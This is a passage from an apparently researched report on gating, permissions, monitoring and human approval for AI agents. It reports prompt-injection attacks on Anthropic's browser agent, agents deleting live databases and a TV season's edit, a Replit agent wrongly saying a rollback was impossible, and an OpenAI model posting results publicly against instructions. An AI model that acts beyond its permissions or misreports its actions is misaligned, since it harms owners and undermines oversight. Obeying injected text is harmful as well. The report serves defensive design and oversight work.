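A limit of 5% is about right for the $20 error. For the $2,000 error, the same limit would allow an average loss of $100 per action. A limit low enough for insulin would prevent the agent from ever reinstating a delivery note without help. A single threshold is therefore either too lax for irreversible actions or too strict for reversible ones.

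Promoting each action separately makes more sense. Based on the figures in the table, the pharmacy could let the agent refund money after about 600 clean runs and cancel ordinary orders after about 6,000. No trial the pharmacy could realistically run would show that the agent can cancel insulin safely, so a pharmacist should keep approving those cancellations however good the agent's record becomes.

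### What voids an earlier approval

Evidence about an agent applies to the version the team tested. Five kinds of change can make that evidence unreliable. The last column is a synthesis of what to repeat after each change.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any behaviour may differ | All behaviour and attack tests |
| Prompt | One sentence can change when the agent asks for help | Behaviour and attack tests |
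| Tool | It may have new effects, or lack an undo | The rating of its actions, and the rollback test |
| Data source | It may contain sensitive data or text that strangers can edit | The data rating, and attack tests |
| Permission | The worst possible effect grows even if behaviour stays the same | The risk tier and the approval rules |

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that enforces this rule for code. MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, uses several agents to plan, write, review and test changes. Each approval must come from a trusted person and can be used only once. It applies only to a specific action, environment and exact version, so approval for the test environment doesn't cover production.

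In one case, the agents finished testing a change at 14:16, with evidence that the right version was running and working. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit. The system cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence, even though the evidence was less than an hour old and the commit was part of the same work. Less than an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks on the new commit still referred to an earlier version of the code, so it stopped instead of accepting the old passing results.

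Nobody had to judge whether the new version was close enough to the old one, a judgement that teams in a hurry tend to get wrong. This was one episode at one company, and the system's main designer also did the analysis. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a change can still happen between the check and the action that follows it.

Approval should cover a fingerprint of the whole deployment: the model version, prompt, tools, data sources and permissions. The code's version number isn't enough, because it stays the same when a supplier updates the model behind the same name or someone connects a new folder of documents, and either can change the agent's behaviour. Long-term memory changes with every task, so including it in the fingerprint would void the approval daily. Regular retests are probably the best way to check the effects of memory.

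An organisation can agree in advance that certain small changes, such as correcting a typo, need only an automatic test run, since repeating every test would be excessive. Medical-device regulators can similarly approve a plan of changes beforehand. In Kang and Wang's registry, a new model version starts again as a draft while the old version keeps working, so a full retest needn't interrupt the service.

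### Anthropic's browser agent

Evidence can also go out of date even if nobody changes the agent, because attackers get better. One example is Anthropic's browser agent, which reads web pages, clicks and fills in forms using the user's own logins. The company released it in three stages.

| | Pilot, August 2025 | Beta, November 2025 | General release, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | All Max subscribers | All paid plans |
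| Test | 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Stronger attacks from professional testers |
| Successful attacks, with safeguards | 11.2% | About 1% | 0% to 0.3% on newer models |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added safeguards. In one attack, an email purportedly from the security team led the agent to delete the user's messages. Anthropic wanted to test more kinds of attack and get the rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release.

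Willison called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to see when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. The figure came from an experimental mode without routine approvals. By default, the agent asked users before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites. At that failure rate, these limits and the small number of users probably did more to contain the harm than the agent's own resistance. The agent was defensible as a beta pilot but would have failed any sensible production gate.

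By November, the agent resisted many more attacks. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* announced the beta and warned that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack on the original test succeeded against the company's newer models, so it replaced that test with a harder one. Attacks on the harder test succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the model that came with the beta, even with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. The tests differ in their settings as well as their attacks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an agent that looked 99% resistant in November would look much weaker a year later, even if its code hadn't changed.

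With current safeguards, no attacks on the harder test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic's help page gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 on a different test, which combines known techniques. These are large improvements, but a test with no successful attacks doesn't rule out risk. If 123 attacks all failed, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 2.4%, and attackers will try other kinds.

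The general release also gave the agent more authority. It now approves actions by itself if a classifier, a separate model that checks each action against the user's request, classifies them as safe. Users can turn this off. Anthropic widened the audience and loosened the approvals at the same time. A more cautious rollout would have made one change at a time, because if incidents increase, the company may find it harder to tell which change was responsible.

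### Review before staff use

Companies often let their own staff try an agent first, as several teams in Pan and colleagues' study did, because internal mistakes do less harm. This reasoning fails for an AI developer, whose staff can give a new model access to the source code and the computers that run everything else.

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model used only inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. It pointed out that tests before public release can't catch harm that happens during training or internal use.

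OpenAI now treats use by its own staff as a separate launch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Isolation protects much less once staff use the model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and source code. Before allowing that use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. 日本時事新聞 reports that before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests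 and checks alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

OpenAI would like to move the first gate even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

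### Demotion

Demotion moves an agent back to a category with less authority. OpenAI did this with a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's tests had missed several kinds of failure, which appeared only when a limited number of staff used the model. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to a public code project.

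OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the ones they missed minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

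Software can react faster than the people who made that decision. Kang and Wang's registry demotes a published agent if its scores fall below a threshold or a better version replaces it. The registry also re-evaluates any agent that has gone more than seven days without an evaluation, and the agent loses its status if it fails. A critical failure, such as a data breach, sends the agent straight back to draft. Kang and Wang simulated these events, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in a real company.

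Small tests make automatic demotion erratic. With five prompts and a threshold of 0.90, an agent that answers 95% of prompts correctly would fail 23% of its weekly tests and be demoted about once a month. Staff would soon ignore the demotions or switch them off.

Live monitoring has the same problem. Suppose 1% of tasks normally produce a complaint, and software demotes the agent after three complaints in a batch of 100. Chance alone would trigger a demotion in 8% of batches, or every two or three days in a limited release with 500 tasks a day. A trigger of five complaints would cause a false alarm roughly every two months and still detect a rise in the complaint rate to 5% within about two batches on average. A single severe event, such as a message to the wrong patient, should trigger demotion immediately.

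Software should remove an agent's permissions at the moment of demotion, not just change its label. Other agents can't find a draft agent by searching the registry, but an application that already has its address might still call it. Kang and Wang also allow a demoted agent a grace period of 30 days before retirement, which is reasonable for a version that a newer one has replaced but far too long for one that is making mistakes.

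Customers still need answers, so rather than stop the agent altogether, the pharmacy could return it to a reviewed trial, in which staff approve every message and change. The fallback drill on Genie's checklist is useful here because enough staff have to be available to take over.

Demotion should be much easier than promotion. At Genie, demotion takes a one-line code change and a review. That is quick during the day, but at night the pharmacy would want software that can demote the agent automatically. Only people should be able to promote it again.

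### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling an agent back to an earlier version changes its later behavior but can't undo actions it has already taken. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission to the public project. By then, other participants had seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by a competitor's model. The leak was a useful idea for training language models, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had leaked a list of patients.

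Suppose on the fourth day of the pharmacy's limited release, a new version of the agent starts refunding delivery fees twice. Software detects the unusual total and demotes the agent after 60 refunds. A developer reinstalls the previous version within five minutes, but the 60 customers still have the extra money. Because each log entry includes the version number, staff can find every refund the faulty version made and decide which to recover.

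They should also check what else that version did, since the fault may have affected cancellations without causing an unusual total. The previous version passed its tests, but the payment provider has since updated the refund tool, so those tests no longer cover the whole deployment. The previous version goes back into a reviewed trial until the developers have rerun the tests.

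## Permissions and human approval for live actions

Each of the 60 mistaken refunds was well under the pharmacy's $200 limit, so no rule on individual refunds stopped them. A launch gate checks an agent on a single day, but the agent then acts thousands of times, often when nobody is watching. The chief pharmacist approved an agent that handles logged-in customers' own orders and refunds up to $200. That approval protects customers only if software or a person checks each later action against it.

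An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that is read-only when a company approves it but gains write access in a later update. OpenAI advises keeping the new access switched off until the responsible owner has reviewed it.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that her new thermometer arrived broken and asks for her $35 back. The agent reads the order and proposes a tool call with the order number, amount and reason, but no money has moved yet. Mandl and colleagues treat a model's output as a draft until a check with fixed rules accepts it.

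Ordinary software then checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer, whether anyone has already refunded the thermometer, and whether the day's refunds are still below $2,000. Mandl and colleagues cite a standard for such checks from the security organisation OWASP, under which the software can allow, deny, modify or escalate an action.

If the request passes, its tier determines whether a person gets involved. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses three tiers. The pharmacy examples are invented.

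| Tier | Kind of action | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | Drafting a reply |
| Notify | Medium-risk, goes ahead while staff are kept aware | Refunding up to $200 |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible, waits for a person | Cancelling insulin |

The middle tier is looser than the one at Dayos, where an engineer had to approve the fix. Here the $35 refund goes ahead and a notice appears on a staff screen. The notice helps only if someone reads it while the pharmacy can still recover the money. IMDA also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, so the pharmacy could move the request up a tier if it is the customer's fourth refund in a month.

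To execute the refund, the software obtains a credential that works only for this task and expires within minutes. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials like this one, and recommends keeping longer-lived ones outside the agent's context window. The log then records who asked for the refund, which agent handled it, which rule or person allowed it, and what changed. It can omit unrelated details, such as a prescription on the same order.

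If staff notice several false claims, they can revoke the agent's permission to issue refunds and still let it answer questions about deliveries.

### Where to enforce a limit

The pharmacy could enforce its $200 limit in several places.

| Place | How the limit works there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction tells the model not to refund more than $200 | The model may misread it or follow a hidden instruction |
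| Agent software | Code checks each proposed call | It checks only calls that pass through that code |
| Tool | The refund tool rejects larger amounts | It doesn't cover other tools that can reach the payment system |
| Affected system | The payment provider rejects larger amounts from the agent's account | It can't tell whether the thermometer was broken |
| Network | The agent's computer can connect only to approved systems | It can't tell a $20 refund from a $2,000 one |

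OpenAI advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the control covers every system that can cause that effect. If the payment provider enforces the limit, the limit applies to this agent, any agent the pharmacy adds later and any forgotten old script. But the provider knows little about the customer, so the pharmacy still needs the earlier checks. OpenAI accepts that no single layer can determine whether an action is safe.

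A rule that exists only in the prompt shouldn't count as a launch-blocking control. These controls have to work when the agent is mistaken or manipulated, which is when it is least likely to follow its instructions. A rule in the prompt is also much harder to test than a limit enforced by a tool. If a refund tool has a $200 limit, a reviewer can request $201 and see whether the tool rejects it. But an agent that obeys a prompt in 300 independent test runs could still disobey it about 1% of the time.

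Prompts are still useful for situations that are hard to cover with a fixed rule, such as when a customer seems confused about a dose. A good prompt also saves time because the agent proposes fewer actions that the other layers have to reject.

IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each payroll cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, so the company in effect makes a small launch decision every month. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. The agent receives only reference codes, not salaries or bank details. It can still make smaller errors that keep the total under the ceiling, such as approving an expense claim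 that should have failed.

### Four agents that damaged live systems

Accounts of agents damaging live systems usually come from the people and companies involved, so the damage tends to be better established than its cause.

In July 2025, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to a Fortune (2025) report based on his posts. The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to production systems. Lemkin was running an experiment, so the agent was at most in beta, yet it could write to a live database. He later said a rollback had restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

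The agent also wrote that it had acted without authorisation, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion is better evidence, because it shows that the agent could still change the database during the freeze. Making the live database read-only for that period would have prevented the deletion.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the PocketOS case to 24 April 2026. The customer and the hosting company, Railway, agree on the main facts. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. From its test environment, the agent used an account-wide token it had found to send a delete command through Railway's API, and Railway's system executed the command immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours and let the user cancel it.

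The founder and Railway disagree about who was to blame and what happened to the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's complaint that Railway let a single command delete the backups along with the database. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Railway says it recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery, which the founder had thought was impossible based on early messages.

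Either of two controls would have prevented the loss. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project and environment, and a token for the test environment couldn't have deleted production data. The 48-hour delay would have given staff time to cancel the deletion, but Railway had applied it to only one of the two deletion routes. The company has since added the delay to the other route, the API.

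Three months later, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) adds that backups restored only part of the data and that the developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. An agent with credentials for only the test database could have made the same mistake without damaging production data.

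The largest recent case, from October 2026, involves the Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge*. An agent deleted the entire final cut of the coming season, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* adds that the deletion destroyed "hundreds of days" of work and that the broadcaster postponed the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server, that a backup failed, and that the season needs to be edited again.

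All three outlets treat the agent's role as reported but unconfirmed. If the reports are right, the agent was working on finished material and needed production controls, regardless of what its owners called it. Read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented the deletion. A tested backup, stored where the agent couldn't reach it, would have let the owners restore the episodes.

In each of these cases, the agent could change live data it didn't need to change. An approval request might also have helped, but only if somebody had read it carefully. The cases made the news because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents cause such damage.

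### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. After staff stop an agent, a token it has already passed to another service may keep working, and revoking the token may not stop work already under way. Similarly, when the pharmacy switched off its agent, the queued cancellations still went ahead.

The off-switch test should therefore cover credentials as well as the queue. After stopping the agent, someone should try its old credentials and confirm that every connected system rejects them. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even after the company stops issuing new ones. A ten-minute token limits this problem much better than one that lasts a year.

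Staff should revoke as little access as they safely can, because they will hesitate to use a switch that shuts down the whole customer service desk. OpenAI suggests removing the narrowest risky capability first. It would automate only steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Human approval is useful only if the reviewer has enough information to reject a request. AWS recommends that each request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the expected impact and what the agent has done so far. IMDA warns against long logs and wants requests to be short and clear about the risk. A reasonable compromise is to show the action and its impact first and link to the history.

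OpenAI wants the reviewer to see the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination, not only the name of a familiar service. For example, a pharmacist who is asked "Use order tool?" learns little about what the agent would do. A better request would let the pharmacist see that there is no second order to cancel: "Cancel the only open insulin order for this patient, due to ship at 16:00. The customer wrote: 'please cancel the second one.'"

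The agent's own reasoning is the most doubtful item on AWS's list because, as IMDA points out, a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. When Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, it withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that including those explanations and the results of tool calls made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. People may be just as easy to persuade, so the approval request should probably show facts from the order system before the agent's argument.

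Users may also need technical requests explained in plain language. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, does this for complex commands and mentions their side effects. In one example, it tells the user that a long database command will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. Such explanations help as long as they are correct.

IMDA also suggests varying how reviewers respond. A simple request needs only a yes or no, but reviewers may want to edit a plan, and a high-risk action can require a written justification.

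The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. IMDA would deny the action by default. Denial works for a request to cancel insulin, because the patient still gets the medicine. It could be dangerous for a request to release an insulin order that the system had put on hold, so the pharmacy should choose the default separately for each action.

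### How often people say yes

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals, all from its coding agent, Claude Code. Earlier in 2026, the company reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 3% of an agent's requests deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the bad ones. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

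Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

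At those rates, routine review would cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of an irreversible action, a $3 review saved $8 because the reviewer caught 80% of errors. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, the review would save $1.36.

The experiment may make people look more careless than they are at work, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and nothing they approved could do any damage. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The decline over a session may be partly because people who click quickly get through more requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic review the default for many customers.

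People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many plan rejections may concern quality and not safety, but the 39% does show that users don't approve everything by reflex.

Experienced users also supervise agents differently from new users. In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Watching and interrupting can work for a coding task that takes an hour, but a refund that takes a second is complete before anyone can stop it.

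### Letting software review first

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those 937 and rejected only six commands that the reviewer allowed. Adding human review to the automatic reviewer would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Willison finds it entirely believable that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite their history.

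Evidence from real use also favours automatic review but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and another model graded the harm.

An automatic reviewer is most useful as a filter. AWS has software reject clear policy violations so that people see mainly the ambiguous cases. The earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions a day would produce about four unnecessary approval requests, few enough for someone to read properly.

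The filter shouldn't be the only protection against the worst outcomes. The World Economic Forum advises against relying solely on AI-based oversight for any critical boundary, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The pharmacy also has too many messages to review, because staff approve every one the agent sends. At 30 seconds each, reading 500 messages a day takes more than four hours. Most of the messages probably just give a delivery date. Software could fill in a fixed template for those and send them only to the address on the order. Staff would then read only the messages that mention a medicine or a diagnosis, and the pharmacist would have time to think about each insulin cancellation.

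### Keeping reviewers alert

Reviewers can become careless even when they get fewer requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, and looking for anyone whose decisions differ greatly from the others'. The World Economic Forum proposes rotating reviewers, setting time limits for escalation and regularly testing them on cases with known answers.

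Response times are easy to collect and can expose obvious problems. If a request takes 20 seconds to read and a reviewer typically approves it in two, she isn't reading it. A long response time is much weaker evidence that she read the request, because she may have been doing something else. A reviewer whose decisions differ from her colleagues' isn't necessarily worse, since the only pharmacist who rejects a tenth of requests may be the only one paying attention.

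Rotating reviewers seems likely to help if people tire within a session, as Anthropic's figures suggest. In that case, the pharmacy should change reviewers every hour or two rather than every few months. But a new reviewer may not know that the same customer made a strange request that morning, so the approval request should mention it.

Known test cases are the best measure because they show directly how many errors people catch, but they take time. If the pharmacy plants 20 wrong requests and staff catch 16, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. At one planted case a week, even an estimate this rough would take nearly five months, and it would describe the team rather than any one pharmacist. The pharmacy could plant several a week at first and fewer once the results are good.

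The planted requests must be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving a dangerous command never ran it. The pharmacy should do the same, because otherwise a pharmacist who approves a planted request could cancel a patient's insulin. If the staff miss many planted errors, the pharmacy should cut the number of requests it sends them before it considers more training.

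## Comparison with software release stages

The pharmacy's developers borrowed the words "beta" and "production" from ordinary software, where teams have argued for decades about when a product is ready to ship. Some software projects have written rules for deciding this, and several of them work for agents almost unchanged. Others depend on properties of ordinary software that agents lack.

### What each stage promises

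An alpha is an early version that may be incomplete and may change without warning. A beta is complete enough for outsiders to try, though its makers still expect to find bugs. A release candidate is a build that the makers will ship unless someone finds a serious problem. General availability, or GA, is the supported release for ordinary use.

These meanings vary between companies. In *And then there were two* (2020), Google Cloud announced that it was reducing its launch stages from four to two, Preview and General Availability. A Preview product may lack features and comes with no commitment on support or service levels. Google Cloud intends Preview products for test environments unless it states otherwise, and says the average Preview lasts about six months.

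Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many computers, sets out more detailed rules in its *API Overview*. They apply to its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use it.

| | Alpha | Beta | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | May contain bugs | Well tested and considered safe to turn on | Ready for ordinary use |
| Changes | Incompatible changes without notice | Incompatible changes possible, with instructions for moving | Stays available throughout the major version |
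| Support | May end at any time | Limited lifetime | Continues throughout the major version |
| Suitable for | Short-lived test systems | Trials, but not production | Production |

Kubernetes marks a beta API for removal after at most nine months or three releases, whichever is longer, and removes it after another period of the same length. *KEP-1635* (2019), the proposal behind this limit, explains that people had begun building important infrastructure on beta APIs, which were on by default at the time. This gave the APIs' developers less reason to finish them.

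A company could keep an agent in beta to avoid production controls while the agent does useful work. A nine-month limit on the beta would force the company to promote the agent, start a new trial or shut it down.

Kubernetes also uses "beta" for individual features. Beta APIs are now off unless an administrator turns them on, but most beta features are on by default in production systems. Kubernetes' *KEP-5241* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect everyone to follow the stages. The distinction that matters to users is between features they must deliberately turn on and features that are on by default in production. The proposal therefore requires a feature to meet all its security, monitoring and testing requirements before beta. To reach general availability (GA), its developers only have to fix problems found during beta.

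The same reasoning applies to an agent. If a "beta" agent answers every customer who writes in, it needs the production controls.

Kubernetes also requires an off switch for any feature it newly turns on by default. *Feature gates* lists a scheduling feature, SchedulerQueueingHints, as on by default in version 1.28, off from 1.29 to 1.31, and on again in 1.32, before it became stable in 1.34. The feature stayed in beta while it was off, about a year at the project's usual release pace, so an administrator could not have known from the label alone whether it was running.

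### How Fedora decides what blocks a release

Fedora is a free operating system based on Linux. In *Which unresolved bugs block a release?*, Keating (2007) told a colleague that the project had "nothing formal" for deciding which bugs should stop a release as of March 2007. A few people looked through a list and picked out the real blockers. The project has since written down each step of the process.

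The criteria increase at each stage, and one that is mostly met counts as unmet. Every nightly build should meet a basic set, the beta has to meet more, and the final release has to meet all the beta criteria and a further set. For example, Fedora Project's *Basic Objectives* requires the installer to complete an automatic installation on one disk, though before beta it can do so by overwriting the data there. The project's *Final Objectives* requires the installer to handle any workable disk layout that it offers by default.

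The installer must not affect any disk that the user didn't select, and this rule is strict from the first nightly build. Wiping the wrong disk may be irreversible, so tolerating it until the beta would make little sense. An agent's prototype should also have a few rules like this.

**Anyone can propose a blocker.** The Fedora Project advises people who think a bug violates the criteria to add it to the list, even when in doubt. Under the same rule, a telephone operator at the pharmacy could propose a blocker after hearing from a confused patient.

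In the Fedora Project, quality assurance, development and release engineering have to agree on whether a bug blocks a release, usually at a weekly public meeting, and record their reasons. Any member of these groups can declare a blocker without a meeting if the bug is on a short list. The list includes an installation image that never boots and, less seriously, a desktop background reused from either of the last two releases, both of which are easy to verify. A bug that isn't on the list has to go through the normal review, even if it seems to be an obvious blocker. A similar list for AI agents could include a missing owner or a live credential in a prototype.

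The groups decide whether the bug violates the criteria before considering an exception. If it does, they can consider letting the release go ahead only if someone proposed the bug as a blocker within five days of the release meeting or a fix isn't practical in a reasonable time. The bug then normally blocks a later release. Separating the decisions helps because a team in a hurry might otherwise persuade itself that the problem was never serious.

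At the final meeting described in the Fedora Project's *Go/No-Go Meeting*, quality assurance cannot approve a release that has an unaddressed blocker or incomplete testing. The rule leaves "no room for discretion", and a release that fails is delayed by a week.

### Fedora 44 at the gate

Two meetings in April 2026 show how the process works under pressure. Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) records the first, on 16 April. Participants accepted an intermittent installer crash as a blocker because they believed it had 31 open reports. They rejected a Wi-Fi bug with a single known report, partly because the same chip worked for one of them. They split four to four over a black screen on one laptop model, so they postponed that decision.

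Fedora 44's release had already slipped from 14 to 21 April. It slipped again, to 28 April, because four accepted blockers remained and nobody proposed waiving them all (sk, 2026, *Fedora 44 Delayed Again*).

A week later, the participants had three release candidates to choose from. Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026) reports that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 security issues of unspecified severity. Nobody knew whether any was serious enough to block the release, so the participants decided it was more sensible to assume at least one was. A launch gate should likewise assume a blocking problem when evidence about an agent is missing. This decision and another security fix ruled out two of the candidates.

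They then waived two blockers. One, reported late, was that the installer accepted disk partitions that were too small. The other concerned keyboard layouts, in software whose outside maintainers couldn't promise a fix in time. The minutes discuss the keyboard waiver under one bug number and record it under another. *Fedora 45 Final blocker bug tracker* (Williamson, 2025) lists the first number. A reader can probably work out what happened, but a waiver for an agent should identify the missing control more carefully.

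The participants still used some discretion. They accepted that the testers had not completed some advanced storage tests or tried installing Fedora alongside Windows 11. The written rule requires an official representative of release engineering, but none attended, so two other participants vouched for that group. These were probably reasonable decisions about an operating system. An organisation that launches agents will face the same problems, so it should name deputies and decide which tests it can do without before the meeting.

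### Microsoft's bug bar

Fedora's criteria mostly describe what must work. A bug bar instead rates security bugs by severity, so a team can decide in advance which ones it must fix before release. *SDL That Won’t Break the Bank*, a slide deck from the Black Hat security conference, reduces the decision to whether the team would delay shipping to fix the problem. It also warns that teams will probably underestimate how easily attackers can find and exploit a flaw.

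Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* has four ratings: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. On a server, Critical covers cases such as an anonymous outsider running arbitrary code. Some of the lower ratings depend on whether the damage lasts and what kind of data is involved.

| What the bug allows on a server | Rating |
|---|---|
| Lasting changes to data in a common setup | Important |
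| Lasting changes in an unusual setup | Moderate |
| Temporary changes in a common setup | Moderate |
| Temporary changes in an unusual setup | Low |
| Disclosure of personal information, such as card numbers | Important |
| Targeted disclosure of anonymous data | Moderate |

These are close to reversibility and data sensitivity, the two factors that determine an agent's controls. The document is only an illustration, and each team has to set its own threshold.

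One convention for rating software faults would be risky for an agent. It calls a feature "common" if the feature is on from the start or reaches more than 10% of users. Fewer than 10% of a pharmacy's customers may use insulin, so a fault in the pharmacy's agent that affected only them could get a lower rating even though it might kill someone.

Microsoft also rates some attacks on a user's own computer as less severe if a warning appears first, even if the user is likely to click through it. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approval request is a weak reason to rate an agent's fault as less severe.

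### When severity sets the rigour

DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software, has five levels based on the consequences of a failure. A safety assessment of the whole system determines which level applies before the software team begins to use the standard. The table combines the objectives in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* with the descriptions and independence counts in Ansys' *What is DO-178C*.

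| Level | Failure condition | Possible result | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Several injuries or deaths | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Discomfort or minor injuries, with reduced safety margins | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Slight inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
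| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developers have to show about the software or how they made it. Independence means someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Rapita's independence counts are three higher than Ansys's at each of Levels A to D, but the pattern is the same. The largest increase in objectives is between Levels D and C. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's 69, but it requires an independent check for many more objectives than Level B does.

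This suggests that organisations could have outsiders verify more of the existing controls on agents in the highest-risk tier, instead of adding more controls. At the pharmacy, the developers might test a low-tier agent's off switch themselves, while the test of a high-tier agent's switch would need a witness, such as the chief pharmacist.

Testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough for Level A. Rapita gives a maximum failure rate of one in a billion for catastrophic conditions, a rate engineers normally measure per flight hour. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, supporting that figure would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. The standard therefore relies heavily on evidence about how the team specified, built and checked the software.

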